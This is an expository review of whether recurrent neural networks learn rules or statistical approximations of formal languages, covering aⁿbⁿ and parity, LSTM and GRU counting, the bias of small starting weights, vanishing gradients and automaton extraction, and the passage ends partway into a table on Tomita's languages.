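# Do recurrent networks learn rules or statistical approximations? The evidence, and the part played by starting weights and local minima

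## Rules, statistical approximations and how a recurrent network is trained

A recurrent neural network is a model with adjustable numerical weights that reads a sequence one symbol at a time. Its only memory is the hidden state, a vector of activations that it carries from each symbol to the next. Cognitive scientists took up these networks around 1990 as models of how people learn language, and the networks have since served as small test cases for whether learning produces rules or statistical approximations. A network that predicts a kind of sequence well may have found either kind of solution. A rule-based solution gives the right output for every string of the language, of any length, because the hidden state tracks what the rule depends on. A statistical approximation relies on surface regularities, such as the last few words or the typical length of a string. It predicts well on strings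 like those in the training data but goes wrong where those regularities and the rule give different predictions.

The dispute predates recurrent networks. In 1963 George Miller and Noam Chomsky pointed to English sentences in which a plural subject determines the form of a verb seventeen words later. A learner who only counted which words occur together would have to hear every possible seventeen-word sequence of intervening words before learning this agreement. Elman (1993), in *Learning and development in neural networks*, replied that a network can learn from statistics without its end result being a record of them. It fits a function to its data, and that function can be closer to a system of rules than to a table of co-occurrences. Whether the function is in fact closer to rules, and what determines this, are empirical questions.

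### The network and its training

Elman's own architecture, the simple recurrent network, has one hidden layer that receives its previous activations as extra input. In a common modern form, the update at step t is

hₜ = f(W xₜ + U hₜ₋₁ + b)

yₜ = softmax(V hₜ + c)

Here xₜ encodes the current symbol (a single 1 among zeros), and f is a squashing function such as tanh. Training adjusts the tables of weights W, U and V and the constants b and c. The softmax turns the result into probabilities that sum to one. Later designs replace f with something more elaborate. The LSTM (long short-term memory) adds a separate memory cell with gates that control what enters and leaves it, and the GRU (gated recurrent unit) is a simpler relative. Van Rossem and Saxe (2025), in *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, write the general case as hₜ = f_h(hₜ₋₁, xₜ) and yₜ = f_y(hₜ), and point out that if two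 different strings leave the network in exactly the same hidden state, it will treat them identically whatever follows.

In most of this work, the task is to predict the next symbol in a string. After each symbol, the network outputs a probability for every possible successor, including an end-of-string marker. The cross-entropy loss for a string is the sum of −ln p over its steps, where p is the probability the network gave to the symbol that came next. The loss is measured in nats, and dividing it by 0.693 (ln 2) converts it to bits. Each step's contribution is zero when p is 1 and rises to infinity as p falls to 0.

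Training starts from random weights and lowers this cost by gradient descent: compute how the cost would change with each weight, move every weight a small step downhill, repeat. Backpropagation through time is the bookkeeping for the first part. It treats the network's run over a string as one deep network with a layer per symbol and the same weights in every layer, then applies the chain rule backwards. The effect of U on the error at step t is a sum over all earlier steps k, with terms of the form

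(∂Eₜ/∂hₜ) · (∂hₜ/∂hₜ₋₁) · … · (∂hₖ₊₁/∂hₖ) · (∂hₖ/∂U)

The long product in the middle causes the problem. If each factor shrinks the signal to 0.8 of its size, about 1% remains after twenty steps, so an error at the end of a string hardly changes the weights that should have recorded its beginning.

### Finite-state, counter and context-free languages

A formal language is a set of strings, and we can classify languages by the memory a machine needs to recognise them. A finite-state language needs only a fixed number of states. One example is parity, the set of strings of 0s and 1s with an odd number of 1s. A finite automaton with two states recognises it by switching state at every 1 and keeping the same state at every 0.

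Recognizing a counter language requires keeping at least one number that goes up and down as the symbols arrive. The standard example is aⁿbⁿ, some number of a's followed by equally many b's. No finite automaton can recognize it. Suppose one had k states. Two of the strings a, aa, aaa and so on, up to k + 1 a's, must leave it in the same state. It would then accept the same number of b's after both, which is wrong for at least one of them.

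A context-free language has a grammar whose rules each rewrite one symbol regardless of its neighbours. In general, recognising such a language requires a stack, a memory that returns the most recent item first. An example is the language of properly nested brackets of two kinds, as in ([()]). Counters cannot recognise it because the order of the opening brackets determines the correct closing sequence. Twenty opening brackets can be arranged in 2²⁰ (about a million) orders, each with its own closing sequence, and as strings grow, the number of orders eventually exceeds the number of values that any fixed set of counters can hold. Some counter languages, such as aⁿbⁿ, are also context-free, but aⁿbⁿcⁿ, which needs two counters, has no context-free grammar.

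### A worked example: aⁿbⁿ

Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024), in *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning*, draw their strings from a very small grammar. It starts with S and repeatedly replaces S with aSb (probability 0.7) or with nothing (probability 0.3) until no S is left. Producing aaabbb takes three expansions and a stop, so its probability is 0.7³ × 0.3, or about 0.10.

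We can compare a predictor that keeps a count of unmatched a's with one that sees only the last symbol and predicts as well as that symbol allows.

| After | Counter | Last-symbol model |
|---|---|---|
| the start marker | a 0.7, end 0.3 | a 0.7, end 0.3 |
| an a | a 0.7, b 0.3 | a 0.7, b 0.3 |
| a b, with a's still unmatched | b 1 | b 0.7, end 0.3 |
| the b that matches the last a | end 1 | b 0.7, end 0.3 |

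The 0.7 and 0.3 in the last two rows are exact. A non-empty string has 1/0.3 ≈ 3.3 b's on average, and only the last b is followed by the end of the string.

For n = 10, each model makes ten predictions after the b's begin, one after each b. The last-symbol model's loss is −ln 0.7 = 0.357 on nine of them and −ln 0.3 = 1.204 on the last, about 4.4 nats in all. The counter's loss is 0. Over the whole language, the counter's average loss is 2.04 nats a string, all of it from the unavoidable uncertainty about n, and the last-symbol model's is 3.46. In bits, the counter's average is 2.94, the optimum that Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025) compute for the same task in *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*. The gap between the two models gives gradient descent a strong training signal, and nobody expects a trained network to settle on the last-symbol model.

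A string has n above 21 with probability 0.7²², or 0.00039, so a sample of 1,000 strings contains about 0.4 of them on average, and two samples in three contain none. In the training sample that Lan and colleagues used, the largest n was 21. On such a sample, a network that counts perfectly up to 21 and uses the last-symbol guess for the b's of longer strings would score exactly as well as the rule. Even over the infinite language, it would lose only 0.004 nats per string, about 0.2% of the total. Training therefore barely tests networks on long strings, and LSTMs trained on this language typically count correctly up to some length and then fail.

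Accuracy is an even worse guide. After any b, the last-symbol model rates another b most likely, which is right nine times out of ten when n = 10 and 999 times out of 1,000 when n = 1,000. Even a perfect counter always rates another a most likely after an a, so it is marked wrong on the first b of every string. For this reason, Abudy and colleagues measure a network by how close its loss comes to the computed optimum.

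### Three tests for a rule

**Behaviour at any length.** The obvious test for a rule is to run the network on strings far longer than any in training. van Rossem and Saxe trained recurrent networks on parity with short strings and found that the error also fell to zero on strings of up to 10,000 symbols. That is strong evidence, though no finite test covers every length. Certainty requires a proof, which Lan, Geyer and colleagues (2021) gave in *Minimum Description Length Recurrent Neural Networks* for several networks small enough to analyse completely. Failing the test can also mislead. A counter that leaks slightly at each step will fail at some length although its mechanism is nearly the right one, and we can't tell from a failure at length 500 alone whether a network has such a counter or none at all.

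Whether a model appears to have learned the rules also depends heavily on the measure used. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, describe a version of Connect-4 in which players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full, and a move is legal unless its column is full. A model that always gives each column probability 1/7 holds no information about the board. On a board with 1,000 rows, its move is still legal in more than 99% of positions.

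**Hidden states that match the rule's states.** This test examines the network's hidden vectors. The parity rule has two states, so one can check whether the hidden vectors for all strings fall into groups that behave like those two. For aⁿbⁿ, the rule's state is the phase (a's or b's) together with the count of unmatched a's. Vafa and colleagues devised a version of the test that needs only the model's outputs. It checks that two prefixes leading to the same state permit the same continuations, and that some continuation separates two prefixes leading to different states. For example, aaab and aaaabb lead to the same state because each still needs two b's. The prefixes aaab and aaaab lead to different states, but both need b as each of the next two symbols, and only the third prediction differs. A check on the next symbol alone would therefore pass a model that confuses them.

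A match between hidden states and rule states is only a correlation. The count may be readable from the hidden state even if the network's output depends on something else. *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (Grant, Goodman and McClelland, 2025) reports such a case. The task resembles aⁿbⁿ with a marker in the middle. The network receives between 1 and 20 demonstration tokens, then a trigger, and must produce the same number of response tokens. In one LSTM with twenty hidden units, two units visibly rose and fell with the count. But when the researchers copied the values of those two units from one run into another, the output matched the transferred count in only 40% of trials.

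**Interventions on those states.** That copying step is the third test, called an interchange intervention. Researchers run the network on aaaaab, where four b's remain, and separately on aaab, where two remain. They copy the part of the hidden state thought to hold the count from the second run into the first, then let the first run continue. If that part is the network's count, the output should now be two b's and then the end of the string. The count is usually spread over many units, so researchers search for it with a method introduced in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023). They learn a rotation of the hidden state by gradient descent, swap some of the rotated coordinates, and rotate back. Using a slightly more general linear map than a rotation, Grant and colleagues found a single direction in an LSTM of the same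 small size that, when swapped, transferred the count in 83% of trials. In wider GRUs, swaps became less reliable as the counts grew larger or further apart, which suggests a graded quantity more than an exact integer.

An intervention tests only the values one tries, here up to 20. Its result also depends on what kinds of map the search allows. When demonstration and response tokens were the same symbol, a linear map let Grant and colleagues align their GRUs at above 95% with a program that keeps one count, and equally well with a program that keeps two. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if the map may be any invertible function, every network matches every algorithm under fairly weak assumptions. They also reached perfect scores on untrained language models with random weights. A successful swap is therefore evidence of a rule only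 when the map is too simple to have done the computation itself.

### The shape of the error

To say why a network ends up with one solution and not another, one needs a few terms for the ground that gradient descent covers. Picture every setting of the weights as a point on a map and the cost at that setting as the height. With a single weight u the picture might look like this:

```
error
  | \                                   /
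  |  \              S                  /
  |   \          .-' '-.              /
  |    \       .'       '.           /
  |     \     /           '.       .'
  |      \   /              '--L--'
  |       'G'
  +-----------------|---------------------  weight u
      basin of G          basin of L
```

G is the global minimum, the point with the lowest error. L is a local minimum, where no small change to the weights reduces the error, though a better setting exists elsewhere. The basin of a minimum is the set of starting points from which gradient descent reaches it. If we add a second weight v whose contribution to the error is lowest at zero, S becomes a saddle point, where the slope is zero but the error falls in some directions and rises in others. For example, with the error (u² − 1)² + 0.3u + v² + 0.5, the global minimum lies near u = −1.04 with error 0.19, the local one near u = 0.96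 with error 0.79, and the saddle near u = 0.075. Two runs with small steps that start at u = 0.05 and u = 0.10 end at different minima. The slope near the saddle is so slight that training can be slow for a long time, and this looks much like a local minimum if we see only the error curve.

A bifurcation is a point where a small change in the weights produces a different kind of long-run behaviour in the hidden state. The smallest example is one unit that feeds only itself, hₜ = tanh(w hₜ₋₁), which has a bifurcation at w = 1. With w = 0.9, the activation fades to zero from any starting value. With w = 1.1, it settles at +0.50 or −0.50, depending on the sign of its starting value, so the unit stores one bit indefinitely. A network that must store whether it has reached the b's needs behaviour of this second kind. If its starting weights make the activation fade instead, training has to move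 them past the bifurcation. Elman makes the related point that two nearly identical settings of the weights can produce very different errors.

### Four explanations of a missing rule

If a trained network fails the tests, the fault may lie in the architecture, the objective or the optimisation algorithm, according to Abudy and colleagues. The data may also be at fault.

A network may fail to learn a rule because its architecture cannot express it, in which case no training would help. One set of weights that implements the rule is enough to refute this explanation, even if no training run has ever found those weights. Lan and colleagues set the weights of an LSTM by hand so that it gives the correct probabilities in aⁿbⁿ for every n, which rules out the explanation for that architecture and language.

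Alternatively, weights that implement the rule may exist, but training may fail to find them. Elman trained a simple recurrent network on an artificial grammar with relative clauses and subject-verb agreement. The network failed when it received the full mixture of sentences from the start, but succeeded when training went through five stages of 10,000 sentences each, from only simple sentences to only complex ones. He argued that the early stages confine the search to a region with fewer false solutions. He also argued that early mistakes last because each weight change is proportional to the slope of the unit's squashing function. As weights grow, units move to the flat ends of that function, where even a large error produces almost no change. Since the architecture stayed the same, the comparison suggests that the search was the problem, but staging also changed which sentences the network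 saw at each point in training. Even the successful network only approximated the true probabilities. The cosine between its predictions and those probabilities averaged 0.85, where a perfect match would be 1.

Some other solution may score better than the rule on the training objective. If the longest string in the aⁿbⁿ sample has n = 21, b always follows the twenty-first a. The rule gives that b probability 0.3. A network that gives it probability 1 has a loss at least 1.2 nats lower on the sample, but an infinite loss on the first string with n = 22. Because training minimises loss on the sample, a more thorough search would be more likely to find this network. Designers usually add a penalty on large weights to discourage such fits, but a small weight can still have a very specific value, and Abudy and colleagues report that training drifted away from perfect weights both with and without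 the usual penalties. Their remedy is minimum description length, which counts the bits needed to write down the network plus the bits needed to write down the data given the network.

Finally, the training data may fit more than one rule. A finite automaton with 43 states, 22 for the a's read so far and 21 for the b's still to come, accepts every string of aⁿbⁿ up to n = 21 and nothing else. Elman gives an example in which 101101, 000000 and 001100 belong to one class and 010110, 111011 and 000111 to another. Patterns in the first class are symmetrical, have an even number of 1s and have a 0 in fifth place, while those in the second have none of these properties. A new pattern, 011101, belongs to the second class by symmetry but to the first by either of the other criteria. More examples would help, but only if they come early enough. A network trained on exclusive-or without the case where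 both inputs are 1 typically learns "or" instead, and when the missing case is added late, the network can no longer adjust.

When several solutions fit the training data, other factors determine which one a network learns, and sometimes it learns the general one. In *Generalization, simple recurrent networks, and the emergence of structure* (1998), Elman trained a network on 1,000 sentences in which "boy" never appeared as an object. After 1,000 and 5,000 training steps, the network's predictions followed the raw frequencies, giving "boy" little probability after "the girl talks to". By 10,000 steps it was predicting "boy" there along with the other human nouns, because the word's other contexts had given it an internal representation similar to theirs. The network was less likely to do this when "boy" was frequent everywhere except in object position, which is reasonable because such an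 absence may well be part of the rule.

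## Theory: what a recurrent network can represent and what its starting weights favour

We can prove which rules each kind of network can express, but the answers depend heavily on how precisely we assume the network stores its numbers.

### Unlimited precision

A simple recurrent network can simulate any Turing machine, the idealised computer with an unlimited tape, if its weights and activations are exact fractions. Siegelmann and Sontag (1992) proved this in *On The Computational Power Of Neural Nets*, and about 1,000 units are enough for a universal machine. Each unit in their network outputs its input unchanged if it is between 0 and 1, 0 if it is lower, and 1 if it is higher.

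The construction stores a stack of 0s and 1s in one activation, q, which is 0 when the stack is empty. The network pushes a 0 by replacing q with q/4 + 1/4, and a 1 by replacing q with q/4 + 3/4. Starting from an empty stack, pushing a 1 gives q = 0.75, and then pushing a 0 gives q = 0.4375. To read the top item, the network computes 4q − 2 and clips the result to between 0 and 1. In the example, 4 × 0.4375 − 2 is negative, so the result is 0. To pop the top item, the network replaces q with 4q − 1 if the item is 0 and with 4q − 3 if it is 1, which restores 0.75 in the example. Two stacks make a tape, one for each side of the reading head.

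The simulation requires the activation to have as many digits as the stack has items. If each unit can only be on or off, N units have at most 2ᴺ joint states, and the network is a finite automaton. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition*, put the limit for ordinary 32-bit numbers at roughly 15 pushes. They also object that the simulation reads the whole input and then computes with no limit on the number of steps, whereas networks in practice make one update per symbol. They think gradient descent is unlikely to find such carefully balanced weights. The theorem also implies that no general procedure can decide whether a given unit in such a network ever reaches the value 0, which is a problem for anyone who wants to verify a rule.

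### Counting with limited precision

Recurrent networks restricted to one update per symbol and limited precision are not Turing complete. Weiss and her co-authors found that, under these restrictions, LSTMs can count without a fixed limit but GRUs cannot, although practitioners had treated the two architectures as nearly equivalent.

The LSTM's memory cell c changes by

cₜ = fₜ cₜ₋₁ + iₜ gₜ

where f is the forget gate, i is the input gate and g is a proposed change. The gates are sigmoid units with values between 0 and 1, and g is a tanh unit with values between −1 and 1. Suppose the weights push all three to the ends of their ranges. With f = 1 the old value survives whole. With i = 1 the proposal enters whole. If g is +1 after an a and −1 after a b, the cell goes through 1, 2, 3, 2, 1, 0 on aaabbb. Setting i = 0 and f = 1 leaves the count alone, and setting both to 0 resets it. The rest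 of the network sees the cell through another tanh, which gives 0 for a count of 0 and 0.76 for a count of 1. It can hardly tell 5 from 6, but aⁿbⁿ only requires it to tell zero from everything else.

Saturation makes this solution easy to reach, because a sigmoid is flat near the end of its range and many different weights give nearly the same gate value. The sigmoid never quite reaches 1, though, so small errors still add up. A forget gate with a total input of 10 has the value 0.99995 and keeps 99.5% of the stored value after 100 steps. With a total input of 5, it keeps only about half. Errors in the step sizes add up too. If a cell rises by 0.99 for each a and falls by 0.98 for each b, then after 100 of each it stands at 1, as if one b were still due. Weiss and colleagues give these step sizes as an example of why their trained LSTMs eventually began to accept strings with one b too many.

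In a GRU the update is hₜ = z hₜ₋₁ + (1 − z) h̃ₜ, where the gate z lies between 0 and 1 and the proposal h̃ₜ between −1 and 1. Because z and 1 − z sum to one, the new value is a weighted average of the old value and the proposal. A GRU can therefore keep its old value in full only by adding nothing, and its units stay between −1 and 1. It could count by halving a unit at every a, but after 20 a's the unit would be near one millionth, and since a GRU cannot double a unit, it would need a second one to count the b's. The simple recurrent network has the same problem, because tanh squeezes the running total at every step. It can count over the lengths seen in training by taking steps small enough to stay in the nearly straight part of tanh, but it starts to make errors soon beyond those lengths. Replacing tanh with ReLU, which returns max(0, x), removes the upper limit. Such a network can count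 increments in one unit and decrements in another and compare the two, though ReLU networks are known to be hard to train.

Weiss and colleagues have a short proof that a simple recurrent network cannot count in binary with just three squashed units, one for each digit. Let −1 stand for the digit 0 and +1 for the digit 1, and let some symbol add one to the number. Before squashing, the next state is Uh + d, where h is the current state and d collects everything that does not depend on h. The states for 3 (011) and 4 (100) are opposites, so when we add their updates, the Uh terms cancel and 2d remains. The next numbers, 4 (100) and 5 (101), both have a 0 in the middle, so the middle entry of d must be negative. But 1 (001) and 6 (110) are also opposites, and they lead to 2 (010) and 7 (111), which both have a 1 in the middle, so the same entry must be positive. Extra units might get round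 this argument for a counter that only goes up, but a binary counter that goes up on one symbol and down on another is impossible in this network even with extra units.

"Limited precision" can mean two different things here. *On the Computational Power of RNNs* (2019) proves that simple networks with strictly finite precision recognise exactly the finite-state languages, and the proof uses ReLU units, which can count according to Weiss and colleagues. The two results are compatible because the counting result limits how finely numbers are represented but lets them grow without bound. If every activation has a fixed number of bits, any network has finitely many states, including an LSTM. The distinction matters little for an LSTM in practice, since a 32-bit cell can add 1 exactly up to about 16.8 million.

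Merrill, Weiss and colleagues (2020) made the comparison exact in *A Formal Hierarchy of RNN Architectures*. They multiply all of a network's weights by a number that grows without limit, which drives every squashing function to its extreme values, and ask how many states this saturated network can reach on strings of up to n symbols. Each unit of a saturated GRU or simple network holds −1, 0 or 1, so ten units have at most 3¹⁰ = 59,049 states however long the string. Ten LSTM cells, each holding a whole number from −100 to 100 after 100 symbols, have up to 201¹⁰ states, or about 10²³. Measured in bits, memory is constant for the GRU and simple network and grows with log n for the LSTM. Adding a stack makes memory grow with n itself, according to *Formal Language Theory Meets Modern NLP* (2021). Logarithmic memory is not enough for nested brackets of two kinds, because after 72 opening brackets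 ten counters by themselves have fewer states than the 2⁷² possible orders of those brackets.

These results apply to saturated networks, and trained networks are not saturated. Merrill and his co-authors only conjecture that what networks learn in practice follows the same order. They tested the conjecture with the QRNN, a relative of the LSTM whose gates depend only on the last few input symbols, not on the hidden state. One of their languages contains the strings in which the numbers of a's and b's differ by less than five. A saturated QRNN can keep a running total of the difference, but a single threshold on its output can check only the upper or the lower limit. An LSTM can check both because it can adjust its updates to the count. Even so, after training on strings of length 64, the QRNN scored 100% on new strings of that length, according to the corrected results published with the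 paper. As the strings got longer, its accuracy dropped earlier than that of the other networks. A finite-state approximation is good enough at the training length because the test strings rarely lead to a count that training did not cover.

A limit on capacity predicts failure beyond some length, but it is a poor explanation of failure on short strings. The GRUs that Weiss and colleagues trained on aⁿbⁿ made mistakes even at values of n within their training range. A finite automaton can handle that range, and GRUs can implement any finite automaton. Having enough capacity does not guarantee success either. Lan and colleagues wrote down LSTM weights that solve aⁿbⁿ for every n, but training typically leads to different weights.

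### The bias of small starting weights

The result of training a recurrent network depends partly on its starting weights, which are usually small and random. In the 1990s, researchers noticed that the hidden states of such networks form sensible-looking clusters even before training. Tiňo, Čerňanský and Beňušková explained why in *Markovian Architectural Bias of Recurrent Neural Networks*.

Their argument assumes that each time the network reads a symbol, the distance between any two hidden states is multiplied by at most a constant C < 1. Suppose two strings have completely different beginnings but the same last r symbols. After the network reads those r symbols, the distance between the two hidden states is at most Cʳ times what it was before them. So the longer the shared ending, the closer together the hidden states are guaranteed to be.

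A single unit shows the effect. Let hₜ = tanh(0.5 hₜ₋₁ + xₜ), with x = 0.5 for an a and −0.5 for a b. A long run of a's brings the unit to 0.69 and a long run of b's to −0.69, a distance of 1.38. If both histories continue with abba, the distance falls to 0.53, 0.24, 0.08 and 0.04. Starting from zero, the state after any string of two or more symbols depends mostly on the last two:

| Last two symbols | Hidden state lies between |
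|---|---|
| aa | 0.52 and 0.69 |
| ba | 0.15 and 0.40 |
| ab | −0.40 and −0.15 |
| bb | −0.69 and −0.52 |

The four ranges do not overlap, and each divides again by the third-last symbol, and so on. If the output layer assigns one prediction to each range, the network is a Markov model, which predicts from a fixed number of recent symbols. If the ranges are narrower where states are crowded together, it becomes a Markov model of variable memory length, which uses more symbols where many histories share a long ending. Such states are nearly useless for aⁿbⁿ. The string must end after ten a's and ten b's, and another b must follow after eleven a's and ten b's, but the unit's values in the two cases differ by about a billionth at most.

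How small the weights must be to guarantee contraction depends on the network. For one tanh unit, the contraction factor is at most the size of the feedback weight w, because tanh has a slope of at most 1, so any w between −1 and 1 is small enough. For a whole layer, C is at most the steepest slope of the squashing function times the largest factor by which the weight table U can stretch a vector (its largest singular value). Tiňo and his co-authors used 16 units with the logistic function, whose slope never exceeds 1/4, and drew weights between −0.5 and 0.5. A random table of that size stretches vectors by a factor of at most a little over 2, so each step shrinks distances to roughly half or less. The same table doesn't guarantee contraction with tanh units, because their slope can reach 1.

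Tiňo and colleagues tested how much of a trained network's performance was there before training. They ran untrained networks over the training sequence, grouped the hidden states into up to 300 clusters and counted which symbol followed each cluster. The counts came from the data, but the recurrent weights stayed random. On a sequence of 10,000 measurements from a chaotic laser, sorted into four symbols, the clusters from untrained networks had an average loss of 0.17, on a scale where blind guessing scores 1. The best variable-length Markov model scored 0.20 and the fully trained networks 0.14. Nearly all of the improvement over guessing was therefore available without training the recurrent weights. Researchers who find meaningful clusters in a trained network should check whether the same network had them before training.

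The second data set came from a nested language in which every 1 has a matching 3 and every 2 a matching 4, in reverse order. Untrained networks scored 0.68 and the best Markov model scored 0.62. Training lowered the networks' score to 0.52, compared with a calculated optimum of 0.477, so it overcame much of the starting bias. It is less clear whether the networks learned anything like a stack, because 79% of the strings had eight symbols or fewer and none had more than 20.

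Some rules require a network that is not contracting. In parity, a 0 must leave the state unchanged, so the network needs two separate states that both persist through an endless run of 0s. A contracting network has only one resting state for each input symbol, and a long run of 0s takes it there from any starting state. *Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks*, by Tiňo, Horne and colleagues, analyses how an automaton's states correspond to a network's fixed points. In their experiments, a state that an automaton keeps when it reads some symbol appeared in the trained network as an attractive fixed point, a value to which nearby hidden states return under that symbol. New fixed points typically appear through a saddle-node bifurcation, which creates a stable and an unstable fixed point together.

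In the one-unit example, some pairs of states move apart once w exceeds 1, but a long run of a's still takes the unit to the same value from any starting point until w reaches about 1.95. Above that, the unit has a second resting value. At w = 2.5, a unit that starts at 0.9 stays positive whatever sequence of a's and b's follows, so it stores one bit permanently. Van Rossem and Saxe's parity networks must have had at least two such states, whatever their starting weights.

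Small starting weights make a recurrent network lose its past quickly, but Tiňo and colleagues give a reason to start with them. A network that starts with complicated behaviour may have difficulty going through the sequence of bifurcations that leads to the desired behaviour. Researchers have disagreed about whether Elman's results depended on his small starting weights. Others have started networks with an identity matrix or open forget gates so that information lasts longer.

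### Vanishing and exploding gradients

The contraction that erases the past from the hidden state also removes its influence on the gradient. The derivative ∂hₜ/∂hₖ, which is the product in backpropagation through time, measures how much a small change in the state at step k affects the state at step t. For one tanh unit, each factor in the product is w(1 − hₜ²). With w = 0.5, each factor is at most 0.5, so after 20 steps less than one millionth of the change remains. For a layer, each factor is bounded by the same product of slope and stretch that gave C. *A Survey of Recursive and Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) states that, in general, gradients vanish if this bound is below 1 and can explode only if it is above 1.

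Bengio, Simard and Frasconi (1994) proved in *Learning Long-Term Dependencies with Gradient Descent is Difficult* that larger weights do not solve both problems together. A unit with w > 1 can store one bit as the sign of its activation, but the sign must not flip as irrelevant inputs keep arriving. We can compute how large an input the unit withstands indefinitely, and how much gradient passes back through 20 steps once it has settled.

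| Feedback weight w | Stored value | Largest input withstood | Gradient left after 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | ±0.50 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 1.25 | ±0.71 | 0.08 | 0.00007 |
| 2 | ±0.96 | 0.53 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁶ |

The more securely the unit holds its bit, the smaller the gradient linking a later error to the event that set the bit. Both columns have the same cause. An attractor protects the stored value by shrinking small disturbances, and the gradient measures the effect of a small disturbance, so it shrinks too. The theorem extends this to any network that stores information in attractors of this kind, showing that either noise can dislodge the stored state or the derivatives shrink exponentially with time.

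Their experiment used only this one unit, which had to end a 20-step sequence near +0.8 or −0.8 depending on the sequence's class. Training adjusted w and the first three inputs for each class, and the remaining inputs were random noise. Learning inputs directly is easier than learning weights that compute them from data, so if training fails here, it will also fail in a full network. Across 18 runs per setting, training rarely succeeded when w started small or the noise was large. When w started at 1.25 and the noise was fixed, success became extremely rare as the sequences grew longer.

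An LSTM avoids the shrinking product because the derivative along the direct path from one cell value to the next is the forget gate f. If f = 1, the product is 1 over any number of steps. The cell is then not an attractor, since nothing pulls it back to a particular value. It can therefore hold any count, but it lacks the noise resistance in the table, so a counter that has drifted by 0.1 stays wrong by 0.1.

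Exploding gradients arise where the state sits near the border between two attractors. Close to zero, the unit with w = 2 doubles any disturbance at each step, multiplying it by about a million in 20 steps. One update can then move the weights far across the error surface. *On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks* (Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio, 2012) proposed the common remedy of clipping, which scales the gradient down whenever its length exceeds a set limit. *Bifurcations and loss jumps in RNN training* (2023) proves that, in networks with piecewise-linear units, the gradient goes to infinity at some kinds of bifurcation and to zero at others, often with a sudden jump in the loss. A network that starts out contracting must cross some bifurcation to store a bit permanently, so the gradient may be least reliable where the network would gain that memory.

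When data contain both short-range and long-range regularities, gradient descent favours the short-range ones at first. The gradient for each weight is a sum over all earlier steps. If each step halves the signal, an event one step back counts about 500,000 times as much as an equally informative event 20 steps back. Early updates therefore depend almost entirely on recent symbols, which the contracting hidden state already separates well. Bengio and colleagues note that short-term dependencies dominate the gradient, and earlier experiments had found that networks settled in solutions that captured only those dependencies. Both the network's initial states and its first weight updates thus favour the statistical approximation.

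A head start does not decide the outcome, because a network can learn a long-range rule without long-range gradients. The network uses the same weights at every step, so a counter that works on ab and aabb already has most of what it needs to count longer strings. In the aⁿbⁿ language with expansion probability 0.7, more than a third of the strings have n = 1 or 2, so errors at the end of a string often have to propagate back only two to four steps. Van Rossem and Saxe's networks learned parity from short strings alone. Vanishing gradients explain failure much better on tasks like the one-unit experiment, where every training sequence puts the same long stretch of noise between the event and the answer.

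## Extracting rules from networks trained on finite-state languages

Around 1990, several groups began looking for a rule's states in the hidden vectors of trained networks. They wrote these states out as finite automata, which people can read, test and compare with the true rule.

### From hidden vectors to an automaton

In 1991 Giles, Miller and colleagues, in *Extracting and Learning an Unknown Grammar with Recurrent Neural Networks*, described an extraction method that needs no prior knowledge of the rule. Their networks are second-order, which means that the next value of hidden unit i depends on products of hidden values and inputs:

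hᵢ(t+1) = σ( Σⱼₖ Wᵢⱼₖ hⱼ(t) xₖ(t) )

Here σ is the logistic function, with values between 0 and 1. Only one entry of x is 1, so each input symbol selects its own table of recurrent weights. In a simple recurrent network, by contrast, the symbol only adds a constant before the squashing function is applied. An automaton's transition table has the same form, with a next state for every pair of state and symbol. After the network reads a whole string, one unit's value should be 1 if the string belongs to the language and 0 if not.

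The extraction cuts each unit's range into q equal parts, which divides the space of N hidden units into qᴺ cells. It starts from the initial hidden state, feeds in each possible symbol and records the cell where the new hidden state falls. An unvisited cell becomes a new state of the automaton, and a visited one closes a loop. The process stops when every state has a transition for every symbol. Suppose a network with two units has learned parity, unit 1 gives the answer, and q = 2. The record might look like this:

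| Cell (unit 1, unit 2) | Answer | After a 0 | After a 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| low, low (start) | reject | low, low | high, low |
| high, low | accept | high, high | low, low |
| high, high | accept | high, high | low, low |

The last two cells give the same answer and have the same successors, so any further input leads to the same answer from either one. A standard minimisation algorithm merges such states, which here leaves the two-state parity automaton.

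A coarse grid may merge states that the rule distinguishes, and a fine one may split a single state into many. Giles and colleagues therefore repeated the extraction with several values of q, network sizes and sets of starting weights, then chose the smallest automaton that appeared repeatedly.

The researchers tested the method on a language unknown to them. A program generated a random automaton with ten states and labelled the first 1,000 strings of 0s and 1s in alphabetical order. The researchers trained two networks with six hidden units and two with ten, all starting from random weights between −1 and 1. Each network began with a small subset of the strings. Once it had learned these, or had gone through them 1,000 times, the researchers added ten strings that it still got wrong. They kept the additions small so that a few misclassified strings could not drive the weights far towards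 a local minimum.

Both ten-unit networks and one of the six-unit networks learned all the training strings. Extraction produced the same ten-state automaton from one ten-unit network at q = 2 and from the six-unit network at q = 2, 3 and 4. The other extracted automata all differed from one another, and most had more than 100 states. The researchers guessed that the ten-state automaton was the right one, and it was. It made no errors on the 65,535 strings of up to 15 symbols, while the networks usually made errors on less than 1% of them.

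The extracted automaton can outperform the network it came from because the extraction follows only one hidden vector per cell. When the extraction re-enters a cell, it continues from the first vector it found there, discarding any drift since then. The networks carry that drift forward, so by this report's definition they had not learned a rule-based solution, though they had come close enough for the extraction to recover the rule.

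Giles and colleagues concluded that the results of training were "fairly independent of the initial values of the weights" and of the number of units. Four runs on one language are weak evidence for that. Three of the four networks succeeded, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 19% to 99% for the true success rate, and one of those three never yielded the correct automaton. All four networks also drew their starting weights from the same range, so the experiment could not show whether larger or smaller weights would change the results.

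### Tomita's languages and sudden learning

Pollack (1991), in *The Induction of Dynamical Recognizers*, found far more variation between runs. His networks also had a separate weight table for each symbol. He trained them on seven languages that Masaru Tomita devised in 1982 for another learning algorithm. These languages later became the usual benchmark for extraction. Tomita's training sets contain only 15 to 24 labelled strings each. Pollack ran ten networks per language for up to 1,000 epochs (passes through the training set), starting from random weights between −0.5 and 0.5.

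| | Strings in the language | States in the smallest automaton | Runs that learned the training set | Average epochs in those runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | only 1s | 2 | 10 of 10 | 54 |
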